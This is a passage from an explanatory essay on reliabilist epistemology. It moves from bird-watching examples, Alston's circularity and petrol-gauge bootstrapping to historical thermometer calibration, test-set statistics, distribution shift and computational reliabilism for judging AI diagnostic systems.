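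The believer and the assessor can also be the same person. When the bird-watcher asks herself whether to trust an identification, she is assessing it just as the recorder would. If someone tells her that she knows what the bird is provided that her conditions are right, that is true but doesn't help her decide. This may be why externalism seems natural as an account of animals and small children, who don't assess their own beliefs, but unsatisfying to an adult who is wondering about hers.

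### Judging one's own conditions

Sosa's answer for adults is to distinguish a first-order competence to get things right from a second-order competence to judge whether one is in a position to get them right. A good hunter can hit what she aims at and also knows which shots are worth taking. The bird-watcher's second-order competence would be her ability to tell whether the light is good enough and she is alert enough to name a bird. Sosa requires the second-order competence only for fully apt belief, so people and animals without it can still know things.

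A second-order competence can be useful without being perfect. Suppose the bird-watcher is in the place where only 20 sightings in 100 are in daylight. As before, she is right about 95 per cent of birds in daylight and 60 per cent at dusk, but she now records a sighting only if she judges the light to be good. The table assumes that her mistakes about the light are unrelated to how hard the bird is to name.

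| How often she judges the light correctly | Sightings recorded | Correct identifications among them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 33.5 | 67% |
| 60% | 44 | 30.6 | about 70% |
| 90% | 26 | 21.9 | about 84% |
| 100% | 20 | 19 | 95% |

If she judges the light correctly nine times in ten, her recorded identifications meet the 80 per cent threshold, but she leaves out about 45 that would have been correct. If she is right about the light only half the time, she is just guessing and gains nothing.

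Judging the light is itself an ability with conditions, since tinted glasses could make noon look like dusk to her. This need not start a regress, because neither the calculation nor Sosa's definition has to require a third-order competence to judge whether she is in a position to judge the light. In the calculation, her records improve because she judges the light well, whether or not she knows that she does. Sosa's definition doesn't require the further competence either, if the second-order judgement only has to be right because she is competent. Somebody can always ask about the next level up, but her judgement at the present level can help her before she answers.

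More seriously, the two competences can fail together. Tiredness may make the birdwatcher worse both at naming birds and at noticing that she is tired, so she may be most confident on the days when she should record least. A third-order competence would not help, because tiredness would probably affect that too. She would do better to ask a friend, or to set a limit beforehand on how many hours she watches.

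A second-order competence is also limited to conditions the person knows about. The bird-watcher can take account of the light because she knows it matters. Psychologists could identify less obvious conditions and so give a second-order competence to the people in Doris and Amaya's objection about credit, who never knew what their success depended on.

### Checking perception by perceiving

Psychologists who study the conditions under which perception is reliable have to use their own perception. Alston thought that probably nobody could show that perception is reliable without already relying on it. In his example, someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Alston wants to check. He could look for himself, or set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photographs. He also imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could show that the goldfinch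 was there, much as astronomers located Neptune before anyone had seen it. The ecologists would still have used their senses to develop the theory and to collect the facts they applied it to.

Less direct arguments have the same difficulty. Perception lets people predict and control events, and different observers mostly agree, which would be surprising if their senses misled them. But people have to use their senses to find out whether a prediction came true or whether other observers agree.

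Alston called such arguments epistemically circular because a person can accept the premises only by relying on the source whose reliability she is trying to establish. He distinguished this from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Suppose someone checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97 per cent of them are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. Her premises are about things like trees and goldfinches, not reliability, so her argument is not logically circular.

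Alston argued that someone can be justified in concluding that perception is reliable, even if her premises come from perception. This holds if perceptual beliefs can be justified without a prior belief that perception is reliable. But her argument can't convince someone who really doubts perception, because that person will doubt the premises too. She also can't defend all her beliefs at once. Alston called a belief fully reflectively justified if someone has shown that it and every premise used in showing this are justified, and he concluded that no belief can meet this standard. He thought that memory, introspection and reasoning are probably in the same position as perception. If so, a proof about multiplication may need no observation but still depend on a source that nobody can check independently.

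Many people feel that Alston allows too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who compared using reason to defend reason with asking a man whether he is honest. It also quotes Alston's later concession that a crystal-ball gazer could defend crystal balls in the same way. If crystal balls were reliable, gazing into them to check their record would show that they were. The encyclopedia suggests that Alston had two kinds of showing in mind, one that requires only justified premises and one that requires premises the audience accepts. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* responds directly to Alston, arguing that his view has more serious drawbacks than he realised.

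The circle is much less of a problem for research on particular conditions. To find out how well the bird-watcher does at dusk, a researcher could catch the birds in nets and examine them the next morning. She would still be using sight to check sight, but in good light and at close range to check it in poor light and at a distance. A psychologist can likewise use a tape measure to check people's judgements of distance in a hallway. Alston allows that we may be able to defend any particular assumption, though not all of them together, and research on particular conditions doesn't require us to defend them all.

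### Roxanne's petrol gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel argued that reliabilists have to approve of a much worse way of checking. His example, a relative of Weatherson's case about the gauge, concerns a driver called Roxanne. Her petrol gauge is very reliable, but she has no idea whether it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what she does:

1. She sees that the gauge reads "full", and her eyesight is reliable.
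2. She believes on that basis that the tank is full. Since the gauge is reliable, so is this way of forming beliefs.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She does this on many occasions, with many different readings.
5. She infers from these successes that the gauge is reliable, and this kind of inference is reliable too.

Every step is reliable, so a reliabilist seems committed to saying that she now knows her gauge is reliable, even though she never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping, and Vogel concluded that a theory that allows it must be wrong. Richard Fumerton had objected to externalism on similar grounds in 1995, insisting, "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!"

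The trouble is easiest to see if we imagine that the gauge is stuck at "full". Roxanne would believe each day that the tank was full and would record another success. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, associates the case with "no-lose" investigations, which can support a claim but can never count against it. A standard rule of probability makes the point exactly. If a new piece of evidence comes in, the odds that the gauge is reliable become

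new odds = old odds × P(evidence if reliable) / P(evidence if unreliable)

Roxanne's evidence is that her belief about the tank matched the gauge's reading. Since she took the belief from the reading, the probability of a match is 1 whether or not the gauge is reliable, so the match doesn't change the odds that the gauge is reliable.

One way to block bootstrapping is to accept Cohen's KR principle and deny that Roxanne knows that the tank is full. But KR as it stands is too weak, because it would allow her to gain knowledge about the tank and the gauge at the same moment. Coherentists could say that this happens when her beliefs about the two come to support each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that James Van Cleve and Cohen raised the same problem for Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which needs only a true and reliably formed belief, and reflective knowledge,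 which also needs a coherent view of one's sources. Roxanne can get both kinds of knowledge by the same steps.

We could exclude her only by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can know anything from it. But to learn that a source is reliable, people normally have to know that some of its results are true, and they can learn that only from the same source or from another one, which they must first know to be reliable too. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, nobody would know anything. This ancient sceptical puzzle, called the problem of the criterion, makes the stronger requirement very hard to accept.

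Other philosophers place the mistake elsewhere. David Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to appeal to a questionable source on any subject, including its own reliability. On that view, Roxanne already goes wrong when she relies on the gauge to tell how much petrol she has. This explains the case neatly, but an externalist will reply that the gauge is a good source whether or not she has checked it. Kallestrup's *Bootstrap and rollback* (2012) diagnoses a generalised form of epistemic circularity. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) defends reliabilism by placing modest restrictions on this type of reasoning, against Jonathan Weisberg, who had rejected such reasoning altogether.

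A reliabilist might also judge the whole procedure instead of its steps. Miracchi (2017), in *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem*, claims to solve both Vogel's problem and Weatherson's by classifying processes according to how a person forms her degree of confidence. Roxanne's procedure leads her to conclude "this gauge is reliable" whatever gauge she uses it on. If half the gauges on the road are faulty, she would be wrong half the time, so the procedure is unreliable. But if 95 gauges in 100 are good, the same procedure is right 95 per cent of the time. A reliabilist who counts all the gauges on the road would then have to approve of it, even though it can't tell a good gauge from a bad one.

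Roxanne lacks a test that would have come out differently if the gauge had been faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge includes a related condition, that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. Roxanne could easily run such a test. If her tank holds 50 litres and the gauge reads "half", she can fill up and see whether the pump delivers about 25.

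Nobody can do this for perception as a whole, but ordinary checks on perception are better than Roxanne's. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and a prediction based on what people saw may prove false when they look again. Because perceptions can conflict in these ways, their general agreement gives us some reason to trust them, whereas Roxanne's two beliefs could never have conflicted.

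### Thermometers before there was a standard

The early makers of thermometers wanted to know whether their instruments gave the true temperature, but unlike Roxanne, who can use a petrol pump, they had no other way to measure it. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how they managed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives his general statement of the difficulty. Someone who wants to measure a quantity X that she can't observe directly, such as temperature, infers it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. She needs a law that gives X for each value of Y, but she can't test the law without already knowing the values of X.

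The choice of liquid affects a thermometer's reading. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all be marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but when the mercury one reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C.

"Water boils at 100°C" is true only under certain conditions, just as "the bird-watcher is reliable" is, and people used boiling water to mark thermometers before they knew what all the conditions were. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments' readings for boiling water differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out of it. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. People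 made the boiling point dependable by fixing the pressure and putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

De Luc also tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water, calculating the mixture's expected temperature, and seeing which thermometer came closest. The mercury thermometer was closest by a wide margin. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, and John Dalton, among others, rejected that assumption. It was hard to see how to settle the matter without a trusted thermometer.

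In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when they were made differently. The NYU notes list his readings for mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass, alongside those for an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of the air inside it.

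| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100°C | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 150°C | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250°C | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350°C | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The two mercury thermometers can't both be right at 350°C, since a thing has only one temperature at a time. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees, and Regnault chose air for temperatures above 100°C. Unlike Roxanne's procedure, his test could have counted against any of the instruments, and it counted against the mercury thermometers.

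Regnault's test did not prove that air thermometers are correct. They might agree because they are all wrong in the same way, as two petrol gauges with the same fault would. Two types of thermometer could also each have passed the test and still disagreed with each other. Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his air apparatus, to measure the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held very little air and mercury works well at low temperatures.

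Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists use a standard they have not justified to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, traces the pattern back to bodily feelings of hot and cold. People noticed that fluids expanded when things felt hotter, and used this to build instruments. The instruments then showed that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to how they feel. If people had refused to rely on their feelings until someone had established when they were accurate, nobody would have built the instruments that established it. The same would be true of eyesight, so this history counts against the idea that responsible people must wait for the research.

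Chang denies that this kind of progress brings measurements closer to the truth, because nobody can compare a reading with the temperature itself. That isn't enough for a reliabilist, who defines reliability in terms of truth. Isaac replies that methods based on different assumptions often give the same figure. Early in the twentieth century, for example, Jean Perrin calculated the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance from the random motion of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar number by measuring the charge of an electron with oil drops, where random motion was only a source of error. It would be a strange coincidence if two such different methods were wrong by the same amount.

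Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence if the methods could share a fault. Two bird-watchers who agree about a warbler at dusk may both be wrong because of the poor light, whereas a recording of its song doesn't depend on the light.

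## What a test result implies about performance under other conditions

Regnault had no true temperatures to check his thermometers against. People who test a bird-watcher or a computer program usually do have the right answers for the test cases, so they can count successes, but working out what the count implies about other cases is harder.

Suppose a program examines photographs of the back of the eye and reports whether the patient has diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina. Its testers collect 1,000 photographs, have specialists provide the correct diagnoses, and find that the program is right about 900 of them. How the testers chose those photographs largely determines whether the program will also be right about 90 per cent of other photographs.

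### What the score guarantees

The population of use is all the photographs that clinics will actually give the program. If the testers picked their photographs at random from this population, and the developers used none of them to build the program, the score is a good estimate of the program's reliability there. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For n test cases, each of which the program gets right or wrong,

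P(|score − reliability| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where ε is the size of the error. If we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 1,000, ε comes to about 0.043. So the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the program's reliability is 90 per cent, give or take 4.3 points. With only 100 photographs the margin would be 13.6 points, and with 10,000 it would be 1.4.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this guarantee holds only before the testers draw their sample. Afterwards, they may have an unusually easy set of photographs without knowing it. In reliabilist terms, the belief that the program's reliability is within 4.3 points of its score comes from a process that yields a true belief at least 95 per cent of the time, but this particular belief may be false.

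Testers can measure how reliable an ability is in a given population without knowing which conditions affect it. In the program's case, a random sample will contain dim photographs, elderly patients and dirty lenses in roughly the proportions in which they occur. But the result is only an average, like the bird-watcher's 91.5 per cent.

### Using the same test twice

Developers usually try many versions of a program, and may test them all on the same cases and keep the best. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 programs that answer yes or no at random, each on the same 100 cases. Every program has a reliability of 50 per cent, but the best one will probably get 65 or more cases right. If he reports that score as its reliability, he is relying on a result he selected because it was successful, much like the theorist who judged the boy's multiplication by 2 × 2 alone.

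Grote and colleagues conclude that a developer can use a test set only once, which is the safest rule but stricter than the mathematics requires. If the developer fixes his list of 1,000 programs before testing any, he can allow for them all by multiplying the right-hand side of the inequality by 1,000. The margin for 100 cases grows from 13.6 to 23 points, so a score of 65 no longer suggests that the highest-scoring program is better than chance. But if he studies the mistakes, alters the program and tests it again on the same cases, this simple correction no longer applies.

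Success on the cases a program learned from is even weaker evidence. Grote and colleagues explain that statistical learning theory can still give a guarantee based on these cases, provided the program chose its rule from a sufficiently limited range. The more flexible the range, the more cases it takes to rule out a good fit by chance. Deep neural networks, the very flexible systems behind much recent AI, often choose from a range so wide that the theory gives no useful guarantee, which makes a fresh test set even more important. A network trained on pure noise can fit it closely and then fail on new cases.

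### How populations differ

A test result also doesn't guarantee that a program will perform as well on a different population. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. A test on similar images would have correctly measured its reliability on those images, but the model is likely to make mistakes where hooks aren't correlated with pneumonia.

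Statisticians call a difference of this kind a distribution shift. They sort shifts by what changes: the inputs, the frequency of each answer, or the relation between inputs and answers.

In an input shift, different cases come up but the right answer for any given case stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote mention a program that grades photographs for diabetic retinopathy and that matched certified eye doctors during development. In a field study in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the photographs because clinics had taken them in poor light. This was an input shift because the lighting affected the photographs but not which patients had the disease.

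The proportion of cases with each correct answer can change even if the cases themselves look the same. Suppose a program is right about 90 per cent of people who have a disease and 90 per cent of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90 per cent of its positive reports are right. Suppose a health service then uses it to screen 1,000 people, of whom only 10 have the disease. It reports the disease in 9 of those 10 and in 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only about 8 per cent of its positive reports are right. Yet its overall success rate is still 90 per cent. A reliabilist who looks only at that rate must treat a positive report as equally trustworthy in both places, which seems clearly wrong. Buijsman's advice to consider the content of the belief gives a better result.

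In the remaining kind of shift, the right answer for the same input changes. Grote and colleagues give the example of covid-19, which mutated so that many of its early symptoms became less useful for predicting who had it. Using a model can also cause such a change. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for estimating whether borrowers would default, which was fair to different groups at first. After a few months, it was assigning higher interest rates to marginalised groups because more privileged applicants had learned to game it. No test before the model's release could have included applicants who had already learned this.

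Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the relative stability of one thing, such as a model's accuracy, when something else changes. Anyone who calls a model robust should therefore specify which changes they mean, how large those changes may be, and how much accuracy the model may lose. A program might be robust to moderately dim light if people can tolerate a loss of five points, but not if they can tolerate only one.

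### Re-weighting a score

Testers can sometimes correct for a change in the mix of cases if nothing else changes. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 eye photographs were sharp and 200 were dim, and the program was right about 96 per cent of the sharp ones and 66 per cent of the dim ones. Its overall score is then 90 per cent. If a second clinic expects 30 per cent of its photographs to be sharp and 70 per cent dim, the weighted average used for the bird-watcher predicts a success rate there of 0.3 × 96 + 0.7 × 66, or 75 per cent.

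This prediction is less certain than the original score because it depends mostly on 200 dim photographs. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for weighted scores gives a margin of about 6.9 points instead of 4.3. Like the bird-watcher's figure for dusk, the 66 per cent success rate on dim photographs may also be wrong for the new place. If the second clinic's old camera blurs dim photographs and success on them falls to 50 per cent, the overall rate is about 64 per cent, well outside the margin. The testers could treat blurred photographs as a separate group, but if their test contained none, they have no success rate for that group.

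Economists re-weight results in the same way when they predict the effects of a policy. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) discusses a case in which smaller classes improve pupils' results more where teachers are better. A government could measure teacher quality in a new region and adjust the expected benefit, but this works only if good teachers make the same difference there. Khosrowi gives a similar example in which extra lessons may help pupils in one place but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Counting how many pupils take extra lessons would not reveal this difference.

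### A limit on how much worse things can get

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a more general result. They call the old population the source and the new one the target. A rule's error in a population is the proportion of cases it gets wrong. For any rule in a given set of available rules,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Here d is the divergence between the two populations. Two available rules may disagree with each other at different rates in the source and the target, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error for any single available rule.

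The proof compares the rule in use with the best rule, meaning the one with the lowest joint error. In the target, the rule in use can be wrong only where the best rule is also wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

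Suppose a spam filter can flag either every email containing "offer" or every email containing "invoice". Of the old user's emails, 30 per cent contain both words, 60 per cent contain neither and 10 per cent contain exactly one. For the new user, the figures are 10, 60 and 30 per cent. The two rules disagree only about emails containing exactly one of the words, so ½d is 30 − 10, or 20 percentage points.

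Emails with both "offer" and "invoice" are always spam, and spam with neither word makes up 3 per cent of each user's mail. For the old user, emails with only "offer" are spam and those with only "invoice" are genuine. The same may be true for the new user, or she may run a shop that wants offers from suppliers and gets fake invoices, in which case the reverse is true.

| | Old user | New user, same answers | New user, reversed answers |
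|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the "offer" rule | 3% | 3% | 33% |
| Error of the "invoice" rule | 13% | 33% | 3% |
| Lowest joint error, λ | | 6% | 16% |
| Limit on the error of the "offer" rule | | 29% | 39% |

The limit holds in both cases, though it is very loose in the first. An engineer can calculate ½d by counting words in the new user's mail. But the word counts are identical in both cases, so the engineer can't use them to determine whether λ is 6 or 16 per cent, or whether the filter's error is 3 or 33 per cent. To find out, someone has to identify which of the new emails are spam.

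Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires correct answers from the target, and that an engineer who had enough of those wouldn't need to adapt a rule from elsewhere. In their experiments they assumed that λ was small. They predicted whether Amazon customers' reviews of clothing were favourable, using programs that had learned from reviews of other products, such as books and kitchenware. The assumption was reasonable because people use many of the same words to praise a coat and a saucepan, but confirming it would have required someone to mark which clothing reviews were favourable.

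They also found that the more easily a program could tell another product's reviews from clothing reviews, the more errors resulted from learning on that product, so the divergence was a useful warning sign. But they had far too little data to calculate a meaningful limit, because the full bound adds a margin for estimating d from samples. With 5,000 reviews of each product and rules based on 1,600 words and phrases, this margin alone would be over 900 per cent, and any limit above 100 per cent is uninformative.

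Engineers sometimes respond to a shift by transforming the data until the old and new cases look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this may not be enough if no available rule does well on both populations. In the spam example, the shop's owner still wouldn't want fake invoices even if the differences in wording were hidden. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces λ with a term based on how often the correct answers for one population would be wrong in the other, but calculating that term also requires correct answers from the new population.

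### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

David Wolpert published a theorem in 1996, one of the no-free-lunch theorems, showing that no method of learning does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen, when averaged over every possible set of answers. Suppose three cases remain untested, each with the answer yes or no. There are eight possible sets of answers. Whatever a program predicts, it gets all three right on one of these sets, two right on three sets, one right on three sets and none right on the last. On average it gets 1.5 out of 3, the same as someone tossing a coin. The average is also half right for any other number of untested cases, whatever method the program uses to learn from the tested ones. So if every set of answers were equally likely, we could learn nothing from a test result about how a program would do on untested cases.

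The theorem shows that past results give no reason to prefer one method for new cases unless we assume something about how the new cases relate to the old ones. It doesn't show that all methods do equally well in the actual world. It averages over every possible set of answers with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that each untested answer is an independent coin toss. Training doctors or programs to recognise eye disease makes sense only if that assumption is false.

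The theorem doesn't conflict with Hoeffding's inequality either, since the inequality holds for every possible set of answers. For nearly all of those sets, a program would score about 50 per cent on a large random test. A score of 90 per cent is therefore strong evidence that the answers in the population of use follow a pattern the program has picked up. But it doesn't show that the answers in another population follow the same pattern.

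With the right assumption, a program can avoid mistakes even when the inputs change completely. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that answer only when they can guarantee that the answer is correct, and otherwise abstain. Suppose a program has to learn the minimum legal length for trout, and its examples show that a 30 cm fish is too short and a 34 cm fish is long enough. The limit must be somewhere between these lengths, so the program answers only for fish of up to 30 cm or at least 34 cm. In a lake where most of the trout are about 32 cm long, it would abstain most of the time but never be wrong. The guarantee fails if that lake has a different legal limit, and the lengths of the fish alone would not reveal this.

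### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they test substances on animals to learn how they would affect people. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argue that such a test is good evidence about people only if there are no causally relevant differences between the two species. But species that perform the same function may do so in different ways. People process 80 per cent of phenol by one reaction and 12 per cent by another, while the figures for rats are 45 and 40 per cent. Even rats and mice, which are closely related, gave the same result for only 70 per cent of the substances researchers tested for causing cancer. LaFollette and Shanks conclude that animals are a good source of hypotheses about people but probably not a good way to test them.

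Their chapter *Causal Disanalogy I* adds that, before tests on humans, nobody knows whether the relevant differences exist. In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a result from rats to people, a researcher seems to need knowledge about people that would make the experiment on rats unnecessary. This differs from the circularity in Roxanne's check of her petrol gauge, because a test on rats can come out either way. The extrapolator's circle is much closer to the problem with λ. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott suggests that many problems in research on large language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

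"Extrapolation" can mean generalising from a sample to a larger population or applying a result to a population nobody studied. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, criticises Steel's definition for not separating the two. Random sampling can justify the first inference without any knowledge of mechanisms. The second faces the extrapolator's circle, in which we need to know that the unstudied population is similar enough for the result to apply, but learning that might tell us so much about the population that we no longer need the original result.

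### Knowing part of the mechanism

Steel answers that a researcher can know enough about the target to trust the result without knowing so much that the original test becomes pointless. In his method, comparative process tracing, the researcher first works out the mechanism in animals, then compares it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in animals, though its effects varied a good deal between species. People who had been exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Khosrowi represents the mechanism in animals as a chain:

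C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is exposure to the poison, Y is cancer, and the other letters are steps in how the body processes the poison. Suppose that humans are most likely to differ from animals at Z and E, and that the poison can cause cancer only through E. Researchers can then check whether exposure produces its usual effect at E in humans, for instance by studying human cells, without tracing the whole chain in humans or giving anyone cancer. If it does, differences between the species at earlier steps don't matter, because they haven't stopped the effect from reaching E.

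This is a good reply to the claim that partial knowledge is never enough, but it supports only a modest conclusion. According to Russo, Steel's theorem applies when the different routes from cause to effect in animals don't work against each other. Researchers can then conclude that the substance promotes cancer in humans if the mechanism is intact in at least some of them. They can't use the theorem to work out how much the risk rises, whereas someone who wants to know whether a program will be right 90 or 64 per cent of the time in a new clinic needs a number.

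Khosrowi notes that Julian Reiss doubts whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle. Khosrowi's own objection is that they were explaining an effect that had already occurred, since people had been exposed to the poison and some already had cancer. Most policymakers lack this advantage because they have to predict the effects of a new policy before adopting it.

Suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people might use them for fishing instead. Statistics from a region that has never had the nets can't show how people there would use them. If the government hands some out to see, it is running the test in the new region. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they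 would do with a net. Neither check requires handing out nets, though he concedes that people may predict their own behaviour badly or have reasons to mislead researchers.

Partial knowledge of a mechanism seems more useful for predicting failure than success, because one broken link can be enough to stop an effect. Someone who discovers that the pneumonia model relies on hooks can predict trouble in a hospital whose X-rays have no hooks, without running the model there. But a model that doesn't rely on hooks might still rely on something else that differs between the hospitals. Steel's method partly avoids this problem by checking a late stage that every route must pass through, but researchers have to know that such a stage exists.

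Francesco Guala, another philosopher who has written on extrapolation, thinks that the claim that a result transfers is always an empirical hypothesis. Steel objects that this does not break the circle. He is right if the only possible evidence is a full test in the target, but a small amount of evidence from the target can be useful alongside a large amount from elsewhere. Ben-David and colleagues calculated when data from elsewhere helps someone build a rule. For a rule that could use 1,600 words and phrases, and populations that differed fairly widely, such data could help if there were fewer than about 3,130 examples with correct answers from the target. With more than that, it was better to ignore the data from elsewhere, even if the supply was unlimited.

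Checking an existing rule can take far fewer examples. If the new user picks 100 of her emails at random and marks each as spam or genuine, Hoeffding's margin of 13.6 points is small enough to distinguish an error rate of 3 per cent from one of 33 per cent. This requires no assumption about how similar the two users are. The circle is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when correct answers from the new conditions are dangerous to get, as with a suspected poison, or don't exist yet, as with the symptoms of a virus that hasn't yet mutated.

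## Judging the reliability of AI systems outside their tests

The new user of the spam filter can mark 100 of her emails and see how often the filter is wrong. A doctor reading a program's report on a scan usually can't check it this way, because she must decide on treatment before anyone knows whether the report is correct. Philosophers have tried to say when she may believe the report.

### Computational reliabilism

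Their best-known answer is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, quotes their principle that if a person believes something because of the results of a reliable simulation, her belief is justified. This applies Goldman's theory to computers instead of eyesight, and Juan Durán has since extended it to machine learning. It is attractive there because nobody can trace how a large neural network gets from a scan to a diagnosis. If justification required the doctor to understand the network, she could never be justified in believing its diagnoses.

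Someone still has to find out whether the program is reliable, and the theory lists indicators for this. Grote and colleagues give the original four: formal checks and results on standard tests, further tests in varied settings, a history of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts a longer list into three types: the program's technical performance, its fit with established science, and whether researchers and others have come to accept its results after debating and repeating them.

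Indicators can also be evidence that a program is unreliable. Durán's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly. The machine had cryptic error messages, operators who had not learned how to respond to them, and no backup safety mechanism. An inspector could have noticed most of this without understanding the code.

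Durán has also changed his view of what reliability is. In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, he adopted the frequency reading, which counts only the outputs a program actually produces. By 2025 he preferred the propensity reading, though he said the choice made no difference for his purposes. But the choice matters when a program moves to a new hospital, because a program, like the ship's depth gauge, can have a perfect record only because it has never been used in the conditions in which it fails.

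### A classifier with a good score

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly, but strictly the score is the chance that the network ranks a random face from one group above a random face from the other. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two groups of photographs.

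Durán denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of this network's output. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang had no theory connecting these with the curve of someone's mouth. His verdict seems right, but it is puzzling for a reliabilist. If the network would be right about 95 per cent of the people it was used on, then by Durán's own definition the belief would be justified. A better argument is that the test gives little reason to expect such accuracy. If the two groups of photographs came from different sources, for example, the network may have learned to tell the sources apart.

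The case raises the question of whether the indicators are only evidence that a program is reliable or part of what justifies believing it. If they are only evidence, a program with none of them could still be reliable, and people who believed it would then be justified, as Norman the clairvoyant is on Goldman's theory. If they are part of the justification, then justification depends on more than a success rate, and the theory is no longer purely reliabilist. Durán's definition allows both readings, since it requires that a reliable algorithm mostly produce true outputs and that its makers have used the indicators "to this end". Treating them as evidence seems better, because an assessor can then use them to decide what to look for, just as the county recorder needed to know that dusk mattered. But Durán doesn't say how much weight each indicator deserves or what to do when they conflict,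 so an assessor can't work out a success rate from them.

### When the setting is not in order

Grote and colleagues object that two of the original indicators, a history of use and the judgement of experts, presuppose a field with settled standards, which machine learning often unsettles. Judges, for instance, now receive computer estimates of the risk that a defendant poses, and people disagree about how far judges should rely on them. A long history of use in court is poor evidence of reliability if people don't agree on what proper use would be. So the theory may assume the standards it was supposed to supply. The objection is weaker where someone can eventually check the system's answer, for example by using a biopsy to confirm a reported tumour.

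Hatherley argues that a program's reliability can be hard to compare with a doctor's. One may be more reliable over the whole population and the other over the local community, or over patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these levels. Brandom's question about barns in counties and states raises the same problem. Durán accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, however, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, since a mismatch could mean that the program was wrong, that the clinicians were wrong, or that doctors in different countries reasonably do things differently.

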